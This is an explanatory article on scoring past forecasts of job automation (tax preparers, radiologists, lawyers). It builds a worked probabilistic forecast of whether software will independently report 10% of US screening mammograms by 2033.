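The Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened. The outcome counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, a confident forecast that turns out wrong scores close to 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The table shows how Frey and Osborne's forecast of 0.99 for tax preparers scores against four outcomes, although they meant it only for the last.

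| Outcome | Did it happen? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people worked in tax preparation in February 2019 than in February 2013 | Yes, 14% fewer | 0.0001 |
| Their number fell by at least 25% over that period | No | 0.9801 |
| Professionals filed fewer than half of electronic returns in 2025 | No, they filed 56.5% | 0.9801 |
| By 2033, software can do every task in the job | Not yet known | – |

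The same number scores nearly perfectly or nearly as badly as possible, depending on the outcome. The success in the first row is also weaker evidence than its score suggests, because the industry's February employment had already fallen by 18% in the four years before the forecast. Anyone who extended that trend would have got the direction right. Average employment over the whole year fell by only 2% from 2013 to 2019. Handel reports these counts, which cover everyone on the payroll at tax preparation firms, including receptionists.

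Frey and Osborne still did better on tax preparers than the US Bureau of Labor Statistics did. The Bureau had projected that the number of preparers would grow by 2.9% from 2008 to 2018, but it fell by 9.7%.

"The Future of Employment" scored paralegals at 0.94 for automation risk and lawyers at 0.035, but over the same decade employment grew faster for paralegals (13.7%) than for lawyers (8.5%). The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects paralegals to keep taking over work from legal secretaries and junior lawyers. A job that is easy to automate can therefore grow if employers use it to replace more expensive workers.

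### Hinton's claim and his advice

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. MRI Questions' *Is the singularity near?* gives the fullest version of the remark, in which he called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added, "It might be ten years but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

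That remark combines a claim about technology with advice about careers. The claim was for 2021, or 2026 on the looser version. It was wrong for 2021 because most tools could still find only one condition in one kind of scan. It is partly right for 2026, since AI now matches or beats radiologists on some kinds of image but has not been shown to read the full range of scans better than they do.

Hinton's advice was much worse, because a doctor who began training in 2016 would have finished around 2021 and entered a specialty with a severe shortage. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an economist's estimate that the number of active US radiologists grew by about 10% in ten years. Even if Hinton had been right about AI's capability, the advice would still have failed because Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance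 programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

Hinton has since revised the forecast twice. In May 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists*. He said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

*He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (Big Technology, 2026) reports two reasons Geoffrey Hinton gave in June 2026 for why his forecast was "a bad prediction". First, cheaper reading leads to more scans. Second, he had based his idea of the job on a former student who disliked dealing with people and only interpreted scans. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but he gives no date, so that forecast can't be proven wrong.

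John Mongan, a radiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, gives a similar explanation in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy*, saying the forecasters understood computer vision but not radiology. That can't be the full explanation, because Handel quotes a paper in a leading radiology publication that also warned there might be "no specialty called radiology" in a few years.

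### Three forecasts about lawyers

In March 2011, John Markoff of the *New York Times* reported on software for searching documents in lawsuits, under the headline "Armies of Expensive Lawyers, Replaced by Cheaper Software". Language Log's *Legal automation* (2011) reproduces the main example. In 1978, television studios paid more than $2.2 million to have six million documents examined, or about 37 cents each. In January 2011, a software company helped analyse 1.5 million documents for under $100,000, or less than 7 cents each.

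The forecast in Markoff's article came from Mike Lynch, the founder of Autonomy, which sold this kind of software. *Lawyers Face Displacement By Computers At Fraction Of Cost* (Recht, 2011) reports that Lynch thought the legal sector would probably employ fewer people in future. He estimated that one lawyer could do document work that had once required 500, and that newer software could halve the number again.

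Lynch was roughly right that the software would save a great deal of reading, though his estimate of 500 to one was too high. In Grossman and Cormack's study of the same year, the teams using software read 1.9% of the documents, or about one in 50. Permission to use the software came less than a year later. Dave Lewis, a commenter on the Language Log post, had already identified the lack of permission as the obstacle, writing that the technology was "way ahead of the legal frameworks". Use then grew slowly, and the number of lawyers rose.

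Lynch's employment forecast would probably have been wrong even if every firm had bought the software at once. In *Can Robots Be Lawyers?*, law professor Dana Remus and economist Frank Levy used billing records from 2014 to study how lawyers at large firms divided their time. According to Handel, they found that document review took up only about 4% of billed hours. If one lawyer could do the review work of 500, the firms would need just under 4% fewer hours in total. The share was probably higher in 2011, before firms had moved as much of this work to software and cheaper contractors, but it would have had to be many times higher for Lynch's figures to imply large job losses.

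Remus and Levy then added up the savings from all the legal technology they examined. ABA Journal's *Experts say AI isn't replacing lawyers* reports that immediate adoption would cut lawyers' hours by 13%, while adoption over a more realistic five years would cut them by about 2.5% a year. Remus and Levy called the 13% a "ballpark estimate", according to ABA Journal's *Will technology create a lawyer 'jobs-pocalypse'?*. The consultancy McKinsey estimated that existing technology could automate 23% of lawyers' time and 69% of paralegals', according to Legal IT Insider's *How much of what lawyers do can be automated?*. McKinsey's figure for lawyers is higher partly because it defined automation more broadly.

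Nobody can check the 13% estimate against employment figures, because it assumes that firms adopt the technology and that demand for legal work stays the same. The conclusion that automation would not put lawyers out of work in the following few years was correct. But the estimate covers 2016 technology, which could not draft a contract from a short description, so it should not be used as an upper limit for today's models.

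Richard Susskind's forecast is harder to score because it has no date or threshold. In *The Future of the Professions*, written with his son Daniel, he argued that professions such as law were on the brink of "fundamental and irreversible change". Legal Cheek, a legal news site, reports that he predicted lawyers would become as redundant as medieval candle-makers and clients without lawyers would become common. The growing number of lawyers counts against the first prediction, but many people now take legal questions to chatbots, which fits the second.

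### Forecasts that were too cautious

Some forecasters made the opposite mistake. In 2004 Frank Levy and Richard Murnane wrote that it was "hard to imagine" finding the rules that would let a computer turn left across oncoming traffic. Six years later, Google announced that it had developed several self-driving cars. Levy later judged lawyers' prospects fairly well. Unlike that forecast, the one about driving assumed a programmer would have to write down the rules, but engineers found that computers could learn much of the task from data.

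Frey and Osborne avoided that mistake but made a related one. They expected creative work to resist automation for decades, and gave mathematicians only a 0.047 probability of being automated. In September 2026, 25 Fields medalists accepted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that AI could solve major problems in their subject. Frey and Osborne's classifier also gave application developers a probability of 0.042, even though they suggested that software might eventually learn to write programs from large databases of code. It now does so routinely. Mathematicians and developers also do other work, so AI may still be unable to do all of either job, but low scores that depended on originality look much less reliable than they did in 2013.

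The Bureau of Labor Statistics also underestimated some declines. It projected that employment would fall 3% for computer programmers and 11% for telemarketers between 2008 and 2018, but it fell 41% and 51%. According to Handel, the Bureau's researchers attributed the drop in programmers mostly to offshoring and the drop in telemarketers mostly to do-not-call registries and caller ID.

Telemarketers also ranked as the easiest to automate of Frey and Osborne's 702 occupations. Judged only by employment, that would be one of their best forecasts, although a rule about unwanted phone calls caused much of the fall in telemarketing jobs.

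### When researchers checked the occupations together

Handel collected 27 occupations that widely cited writings on automation had named as vulnerable, including lawyers, paralegals and tax preparers. Their combined employment grew by 7.5% from 2008 to 2018, slightly faster than American employment as a whole (6.6%) and close to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projection (7.8%).

The article also checks how unusual large declines are. A 47% fall over 20 years would mean losing about a quarter of all jobs each decade. From 1999 to 2018, only 15% of occupations shrank that fast, and they held 9% of jobs at the start. A forecast of such a steep fall in one profession therefore needs strong evidence specific to that profession. But the data end before generative AI, so they can't rule out a faster decline now.

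The forecasts look better in a comparison across countries. OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* found that over about a decade employment grew by 6% in high-risk occupations and by 18% in low-risk ones. If the two groups had started with equal employment, the high-risk group's share would have fallen from 50% to about 47%. The predicted job losses didn't occur, but the risk ranking was somewhat useful for predicting which jobs would grow more slowly.

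Automation may not have caused the whole gap, because high-risk jobs can also be easier to move abroad or belong to industries that are shrinking for other reasons. The pattern reversed between countries, where those with higher automation risk in 2012 later had faster employment growth. A risk ranking is therefore a reasonable starting point for comparing large groups of occupations, but it is much less reliable for a single profession, as the growth in paralegals shows.

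### Are radiologists the canary in the coal mine?

The economist Joshua Gans attended Hinton's talk and found the argument compelling at the time. The prediction failed, and Gans now compares radiology to the canaries that miners used to take underground because toxic gas would kill the birds before it killed people. A live canary meant that the air was safe, although a dead one might have died of something else. Radiology looked like one of the jobs most vulnerable to AI, so Gans argues that its survival should make people more confident that AI won't displace workers elsewhere.

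Radiologists' success is strong evidence that AI won't displace other workers only if radiologists face the same danger. Licences, payment rules and the fear of lawsuits protect them from AI competition that copywriters and customer service agents would have to face. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will soon displace many unprotected office workers. Because of their protections, radiologists might have an 80% chance of thriving in 2026 if that displacement is coming and a 95% chance if it isn't. Learning that they are thriving then raises the probability of no displacement only from 50% to 54% (0.95 ÷ 1.75).

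If radiologists had no special protection, the 80% might be 20%, and the same news would raise the probability to 83%. Gans's argument is therefore much stronger for other physicians, who have similar protections, than for office workers in general. It is also weak for tax preparers, most of whom need no licence. Even for physicians, it describes the AI of the past ten years, and they may not fare as well in the next ten.

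### Successes that nobody remembers

Hinton's forecast is famous partly because it failed so clearly. A forecast that little would change attracts less attention, and hardly anyone revisits it when it comes true. Suppose 60 of 100 predictions are correct. If people later remember only ten of the failures and two of the successes, forecasters will appear to have been right 17% of the time instead of 60%.

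At least two successful forecasts about radiology have been forgotten. After Hinton's talk, Gans and his co-authors examined what radiologists do and concluded in their book *Prediction Machines* that humans would keep five roles in medical imaging in the short and medium term, including choosing the image and overruling the machine. They hedged about whether radiologists would fill those roles, which made the forecast harder to get wrong. Handel was more specific, writing in 2022 that the automation of radiology would probably be "gradual and far from realized by 2026".

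Markoff's 2011 article contained a good forecast about capability as well as the bad one about employment. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell said that a ten-year transition was beginning, after which computers would "understand quite a bit about language". "Quite a bit" is vague, but by 2021 language models could write fluent text and answer questions, so a fair scorer would count this as correct.

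Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the forecasts before looking at the results, for instance by scoring every prediction in one article or all 702 occupations. The forecasts about radiologists and lawyers in this section are well known partly because they failed, so the share that failed is not a base rate for new forecasts.

### What forecasters expect now

Recent forecasts are often easier to score, though not always. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. The warning has a deadline and a threshold, but it is worded as something that "could" happen, so no outcome would prove it wrong. Official statistics also have no category for entry-level white-collar jobs. Amodei has more recently argued that AI may also transform and expand some kinds of work.

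The Forecasting Research Institute defined its question more carefully. It asked experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments) when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median answer of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

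Those dates assume the milestone arrives this century. A forecaster who accepts 2050 as the median on that assumption, but sees a 20% chance that the milestone won't arrive by 2100, gives it only a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The word "every" also pushes the dates back, because the hardest occupation determines when AI reaches the milestone. AI could outperform nearly all tax preparers or radiologists at their non-physical work decades earlier without changing the answer. The question covers only capability, so even a correct answer wouldn't show when courts would stop requiring a lawyer's signature.

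## Building a forecast step by step

The question is whether software will report at least 10% of US screening mammograms, with no radiologist reading them, by 31 December 2033. The forecast is scored on mammograms done in calendar year 2033. A mammogram counts as autonomous if no radiologist opened the images before the result went out, even if a radiologist signed the report in a batch. The autonomous share in December 2026 is close to zero.

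Every probability below is illustrative. The numbers show how to combine the evidence, and a forecaster with better information should replace them.

### Choosing a reference class

The four histories suggest how long adoption takes once a technology works. In this table, common use means more than half of cases.

| Change | Evidence or first pilot | Permission | Common use | Permission to common use |
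|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology-assisted document review | 2011 | 2012 | Not by January 2026 | Nearly 14 years so far |
| Computer-aided detection (CAD) in mammography | By 1998 | 1998 | About 2005 | About 7 years |
| Autonomous retinal screening | 2017 | 2018 | Not by 2023 | Over 5 years |
| Autonomous reports on normal chest X-rays (Europe) | By 2022 | 2022 | Not by 2026 | Over 4 years |
| Electronic tax filing | 1986 | 1990 (nationwide) | 2005 | 15 years |
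| Electronic filing in federal bankruptcy courts | 1996 | 2000 (national rollout) | By 2005 | At most 5 years |

Most of the delay came after permission. These lags are probably too short as a guide, because the table omits technologies that were never permitted and so have no lag to measure.

Electronic filing is a poor match for the mammography question because no professional lost a fee when it replaced paper. The retinal and chest X-ray products are much closer, since both issue a medical result without a specialist. Neither seems to have reached 10% of eligible patients in its first four years. Computer-aided detection (CAD) only assisted radiologists, but it involved the same exam and the same payers. It was used on under 5% of screening mammograms in 2001 and on 39% of Medicare's in 2004.

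So one of the three cases reached 10% within about four years of permission and, where it mattered, payment. A common correction for small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 2 in 5, or 40%. The same correction applied to only the two autonomous products gives 1 in 4, or 25%. A figure between 25% and 40% is a reasonable starting point for the last of the barriers below.

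### The five barriers

**FDA authorisation (0.6).** A clinic can't use an assistive product without a radiologist, because the federal rules in eCFR's *Quality standards* require every device used in mammography to have met the FDA's requirements for its intended use. Authorisation by 2033 looks more likely than not because the European certificate for Vara's software gives the agency an example to examine and the evidence is improving. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms. If radiologists had read only the exams that AI rated as high-risk, human reading would have fallen by about 70%, and 2.7% of the cancers found at screening would have been missed.

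The Norwegian researchers used past exams, so their results didn't affect any woman's care. At the American detection rate of 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women, missing 2.7% would mean about 110 missed cancers per million women screened. The FDA would want to know how many other cancers the software found that radiologists had missed. In the German study of Vara's assistive software, the AI group had more cancers detected and slightly fewer recalls (37.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 38.3), according to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026).

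Professional opposition lowers the estimate. In 2020 the two main American radiology organisations, the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), asked the FDA to hold off on even developing a route to market for autonomous AI (Ridley, *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*). In 2026 comments on a petition about detection software, the ACR still wanted rules on who counts as a "qualified end user", which would be hard to apply to software that works without one.

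**The physician-interpretation rule (0.5).** Congress wrote this rule, so the FDA can't repeal it. A 1992 law in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* says the quality standards for mammography must require a certified physician to interpret the exam. The interpreting physician must also sign the written report. An agency might argue that a physician who supervises the software is interpreting its exams, but that reading is strained and somebody would probably challenge it in court. The law exempts Department of Veterans Affairs facilities, so adoption could start there, but they screen far too few women to supply 10% of the national total. Congress rarely revisits such details, so 0.5 is generous.

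The FDA's own regulations would also need to change. To stay qualified, a radiologist must read at least 960 mammograms every two years. A radiologist who now reads 1,200 would read only 480 if software cleared 60% of them. Trainees, who generally have to read 240 exams under supervision within six months, would have fewer normal exams to learn from. The FDA could lower these numbers, but it has reason to be careful, because clinicians in one study became about 6% worse at finding tumours unaided after several months of working with AI (cited in Bengio, Clare et al., 2026, *International AI Safety Report*).

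**Payment (0.7).** Medicare defines a screening mammogram as including a physician's interpretation (Code of Federal Regulations, *Mammography services*, 2020). It already pays for autonomous retinal exams, so it has no general objection to paying for software reports. Private insurers could also start paying before Medicare does, since many women who have mammograms are too young for Medicare.

**Insurance (0.8).** Malpractice insurers may exclude autonomous reading from coverage or charge prohibitive premiums for it. This barrier is the easiest of the five to get around because a developer can accept liability by contract, as the maker of the retinal system did.

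**Spread to 10% (0.35).** Clinics then have to buy the software and use it without a radiologist. If it cleared half of the exams at each site that used it, sites that do 20% of the country's screening would have to adopt it. If it cleared 70%, as in the Norwegian study, sites that do about 14% of it would be enough.

### Multiplying the probabilities

All five barriers have to fall, so the simplest estimate is their product:

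0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.059, or about 6%

Four of the five numbers are at least 50%, and someone looking at them one at a time might guess that the answer was about a third.

Forecasters can also easily make the opposite mistake of dividing the path into so many steps that almost any outcome looks unlikely. Ten barriers, each with a 90% chance of being cleared, give only a 35% chance overall. Each barrier on the list should be one that could still stop the outcome after all the others were cleared. Payment and insurance qualify, but hospital committees' approval of the purchase doesn't, because it is already part of the spread to 10%.

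### Why the barriers fall together

The 6% is exact only if the barriers are independent, or if each probability already assumes that the earlier barriers have fallen. People rarely make that assumption when they estimate. They might put the chance that Medicare pays for autonomous mammography at 0.7, based on Medicare as it is today. But the chance would be higher if Congress had just repealed the physician rule, because Medicare would be under much more pressure to pay.

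Several causes affect more than one barrier. Good results from Europe could persuade the FDA, Congress and insurers, and a widely reported missed cancer could frighten all three. The radiology profession lobbies both the FDA and insurers, and in the model by Fooken and colleagues its influence affects both coverage and review rules.

One way to include this is to imagine two political climates. In the permissive one, regulators and payers want autonomous AI to work, and the profession has stopped fighting it. In the restrictive one, regulators and payers are wary of it. This example gives the permissive climate a 30% chance and the restrictive one a 70% chance.

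| Barrier | Permissive | Restrictive | Average | Given that earlier barriers fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA authorisation | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Physician rule | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Payment | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Insurance | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Spread to 10% | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| All five | 31% | 2.2% | | |

The averages are almost the same as before, but the answer is not:

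0.3 × 31% + 0.7 × 2.2% ≈ 11%

Treating the barriers as independent roughly halved the estimated probability of the outcome. As the last column shows, each barrier that falls is evidence that the climate is permissive, which improves the odds that the next one will fall. About 86% of the final probability comes from the permissive climate, so research into which climate the country is heading for would improve the forecast most. A more precise estimate of what malpractice insurers will do would add little.

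The 11% is still sensitive to the individual numbers. A forecaster who thought 0.5 was too high for an Act of Congress and halved the physician-rule row in both climates would get about 5%.

### How long the spread would take

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

s(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

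Here s is the share of cases at time t, m is the date when the share reaches 50%, and r is the growth rate. The curve is easier to use in terms of odds, meaning the share of cases that use the technology divided by the share that don't. On a logistic curve, the odds grow by the same percentage every year.

The growth rate comes from computer-aided detection (CAD), which radiologists used for the same exam. They used it for an assumed 5% of screening mammograms in 2001 and for 74% of Medicare screening mammograms in 2008.

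1. The odds were 5 ÷ 95 = 0.053 in 2001 and 74 ÷ 26 = 2.85 in 2008, a 54-fold rise.
2. The growth rate is r = ln(54) ÷ 7, or about 0.57 a year.
3. Going from 1% to 10% raises the odds from 1:99 to 1:9, which is 11-fold.
4. That takes ln(11) ÷ 0.57, or about 4.2 years.

The 5% is a weak point because the source gives only "less than 5%". The paper with the 74% figure appeared in 2010, and mistakenly using that year instead of the year of its data would give a rate of 0.44 and a wait of 5.4 years. The 2004 counts in *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* allow two more checks, one of them on diagnostic mammograms, which are for women with symptoms or a history of breast disease.

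| Data used | Growth rate | Years from 1% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% in 2001, 74% in 2008 | 0.57 | 4.2 |
| 2% in 2001, 74% in 2008 | 0.70 | 3.4 |
| 1% in 2001, 74% in 2008 | 0.81 | 3.0 |
| 5% in 2001, 74% in 2008, with a ceiling of 80% | 0.74 | 3.3 |
| 39% in 2004, 74% in 2008 | 0.37 | 6.5 |
| Diagnostic mammograms: 20% in 2004, 50% in 2008 | 0.35 | 6.8 |

The forecast uses a ceiling of 80% because some clinics may never adopt a product. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* reports that CAD use in the United States was stable from 2008 to 2016, which suggests that growth had nearly stopped by 2008. A ceiling also helps explain why the growth rates from 2004 to 2008 are so much lower than the rate for the whole period. The early years are the better guide to growth from 1% to 10%, though their rate depends on the uncertain figure for 2001.

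To average 10% over 2033, the share should pass 10% around the middle of that year. At the CAD rate, software would have to report 1% of mammograms by about spring 2029. That leaves less than two and a half years for the FDA, Congress, the payers and the insurers to act, and for the first clinics to start. On the fastest assumption in the table, software could reach 1% as late as the middle of 2030. On the two slowest, it would have to reach 1% by about the start of 2027, which is no longer realistic.

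So the first four barriers have to fall by about 2029, although the probabilities above allow them until 2033. The 0.35 for the last barrier has to account for that difference, and it looks too high unless autonomous software spreads faster than CAD did. That could happen, because a clinic that is short of radiologists has more to gain from autonomous software than from CAD. But Medicare paid extra for CAD, while a practice that owns its scanners and employs its own radiologists may lose fees on autonomous reports. Halving both the last row and the physician-rule row lowers the forecast to about 3%. A range of 3% to 11% is defensible, and the lower half is more consistent with the 2029 deadline.

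### What should change the forecast

A forecaster should decide in advance which events would change the forecast and by how much. The two-climate example gives the size of each change. The first four events in the table remove barriers and build on one another, so the new forecast for each is the 11% divided by the chance that those barriers would fall. The last three events don't remove a barrier, but they are evidence about the climate.

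| Event | Forecast afterwards, starting from 11% |
|---|---|
| FDA authorises software to report normal mammograms alone | 18% |
| Congress also removes the physician rule | 31% |
| Medicare and private insurers also agree to pay | 39% |
| Malpractice insurers also agree to cover it | 45% |
| The American College of Radiology drops its opposition | 18% |
| A European programme publishes a good first year of autonomous reading | 15% |
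| A programme suspends autonomous reading after missed cancers | 6% |

Suppose the American College of Radiology is three times as likely to drop its opposition in a permissive climate as in a restrictive one. If it does drop its opposition, the odds of a permissive climate move from 30:70 to 90:70, or a probability of 56%. The forecast becomes 0.56 × 31% + 0.44 × 2.2%, or about 18%. The table uses a factor of two for the good European results and a factor of three, in favor of the restrictive climate, for a suspension. These factors are guesses, but writing them down stops a forecaster from treating every piece of news as decisive.

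The size of an update should depend as much on when an event happens as on what happens. FDA authorisation in 2027 should raise the forecast to 18% or more, while authorisation in 2032 should barely change it. If the FDA has authorised nothing of the kind by the end of 2029, the forecast should fall to 1% or 2%.

Another study in which AI matches radiologists on past exams should barely change the forecast, which is already based on the assumption that the software works. European certification was a bigger step, but the first national screening guideline to permit autonomous reading would be better evidence than certification of a second company.

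### When past lags deserve less weight

All of this relies on history, and there are good reasons to think AI in 2026 is different. The tools in the four histories mostly did one job each. A law firm had to buy document-review software, set it up and train it on every new case. A general-purpose model can take on a new task as soon as someone thinks to ask. That is part of the reason most of the federal judges who answered a 2025 survey had used AI within three years of ChatGPT's release. Bengio and colleagues report that coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years. Old adoption curves probably underestimate how fast AI will spread in assistive work that needs nobody's consent.

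Mammography benefits less from this because federal rules tie each device to an intended use. A hospital's general chatbot may become excellent at reading mammograms and still not be legal to use for reporting them.

People can also bypass a profession by asking a chatbot, but mammogram patients can do this only partly. Federal law entitles a woman to have her mammogram sent to her on request, and she could show it to a chatbot for a second opinion. But she still needs a certified facility to take the X-ray, and that facility still has to get a physician's report. Her use of AI might be valuable, but it would add nothing to the 10%.

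Staff shortages could do more to delay opposition, because they make a radiologist's time more valuable and so shrink the margin lost on each report that software takes over. In Fooken and colleagues' example, with a margin of $50, opposition begins when AI can write 38% of the reports alone. If a shortage cut the margin to $30 and left the savings unchanged, opposition would begin only at about 81%. At $25 or less, it would never begin. Shortages don't always have this effect, as California's lack of court reporters showed.

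AI's capabilities have changed fastest. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its diagnostic system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases the system was right 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases the scores were 80% and 47%. Scores on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects, have risen even faster. In October 2025 the best agent matched or beat a human professional's work on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. None of the technologies in the four histories improved nearly that fast.

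Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposing view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They separate progress in AI methods from building useful products, and both from adoption, which depends on how fast people and organisations can change. In work where errors are dangerous, they expect safety concerns to keep adoption far behind what the technology can do. On this view, a jump from 2.5% to 41.3% is little help in predicting when a hospital will adopt AI, because low scores were not the reason it had held off.

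Vara's experience partly supports them. The company writes that the obstacle to autonomous mammography "had little to do with the performance of the algorithms". It attributes the delay to proving that the software stayed safe at every site and to building in human oversight. Vara has a commercial reason to emphasise this, since its monitoring system sets it apart from competitors, but a company that sells AI would more naturally boast about accuracy.

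Bengio and colleagues present both sides without choosing one. They estimate that health care AI often needs three to five more years to reach widespread use after it matches human accuracy in research, to allow for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and physician training. That is optimistic compared with autonomous retinal screening, which still reached fewer than 5% of diabetic patients up to six years after its main trial. They also give no threshold for "widespread", so the estimate would be hard to score. They add that forecasters expect self-driving vehicles to remain limited in 2030 because of cultural resistance, infrastructure and regulation.

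The two sides disagree less about mammography than about the professions in general, because better AI directly affects only some of the barriers. If the software became so good that FDA authorisation was certain in either climate, the forecast would rise only from 11% to 14%. The forecast after an actual authorisation is higher, at 18%, because an authorisation is also evidence that the climate is permissive, while better software alone is not. If better software also changed minds in Congress and among payers, doubling the chance of a permissive climate from 30% to 60%, the forecast would reach 23%.
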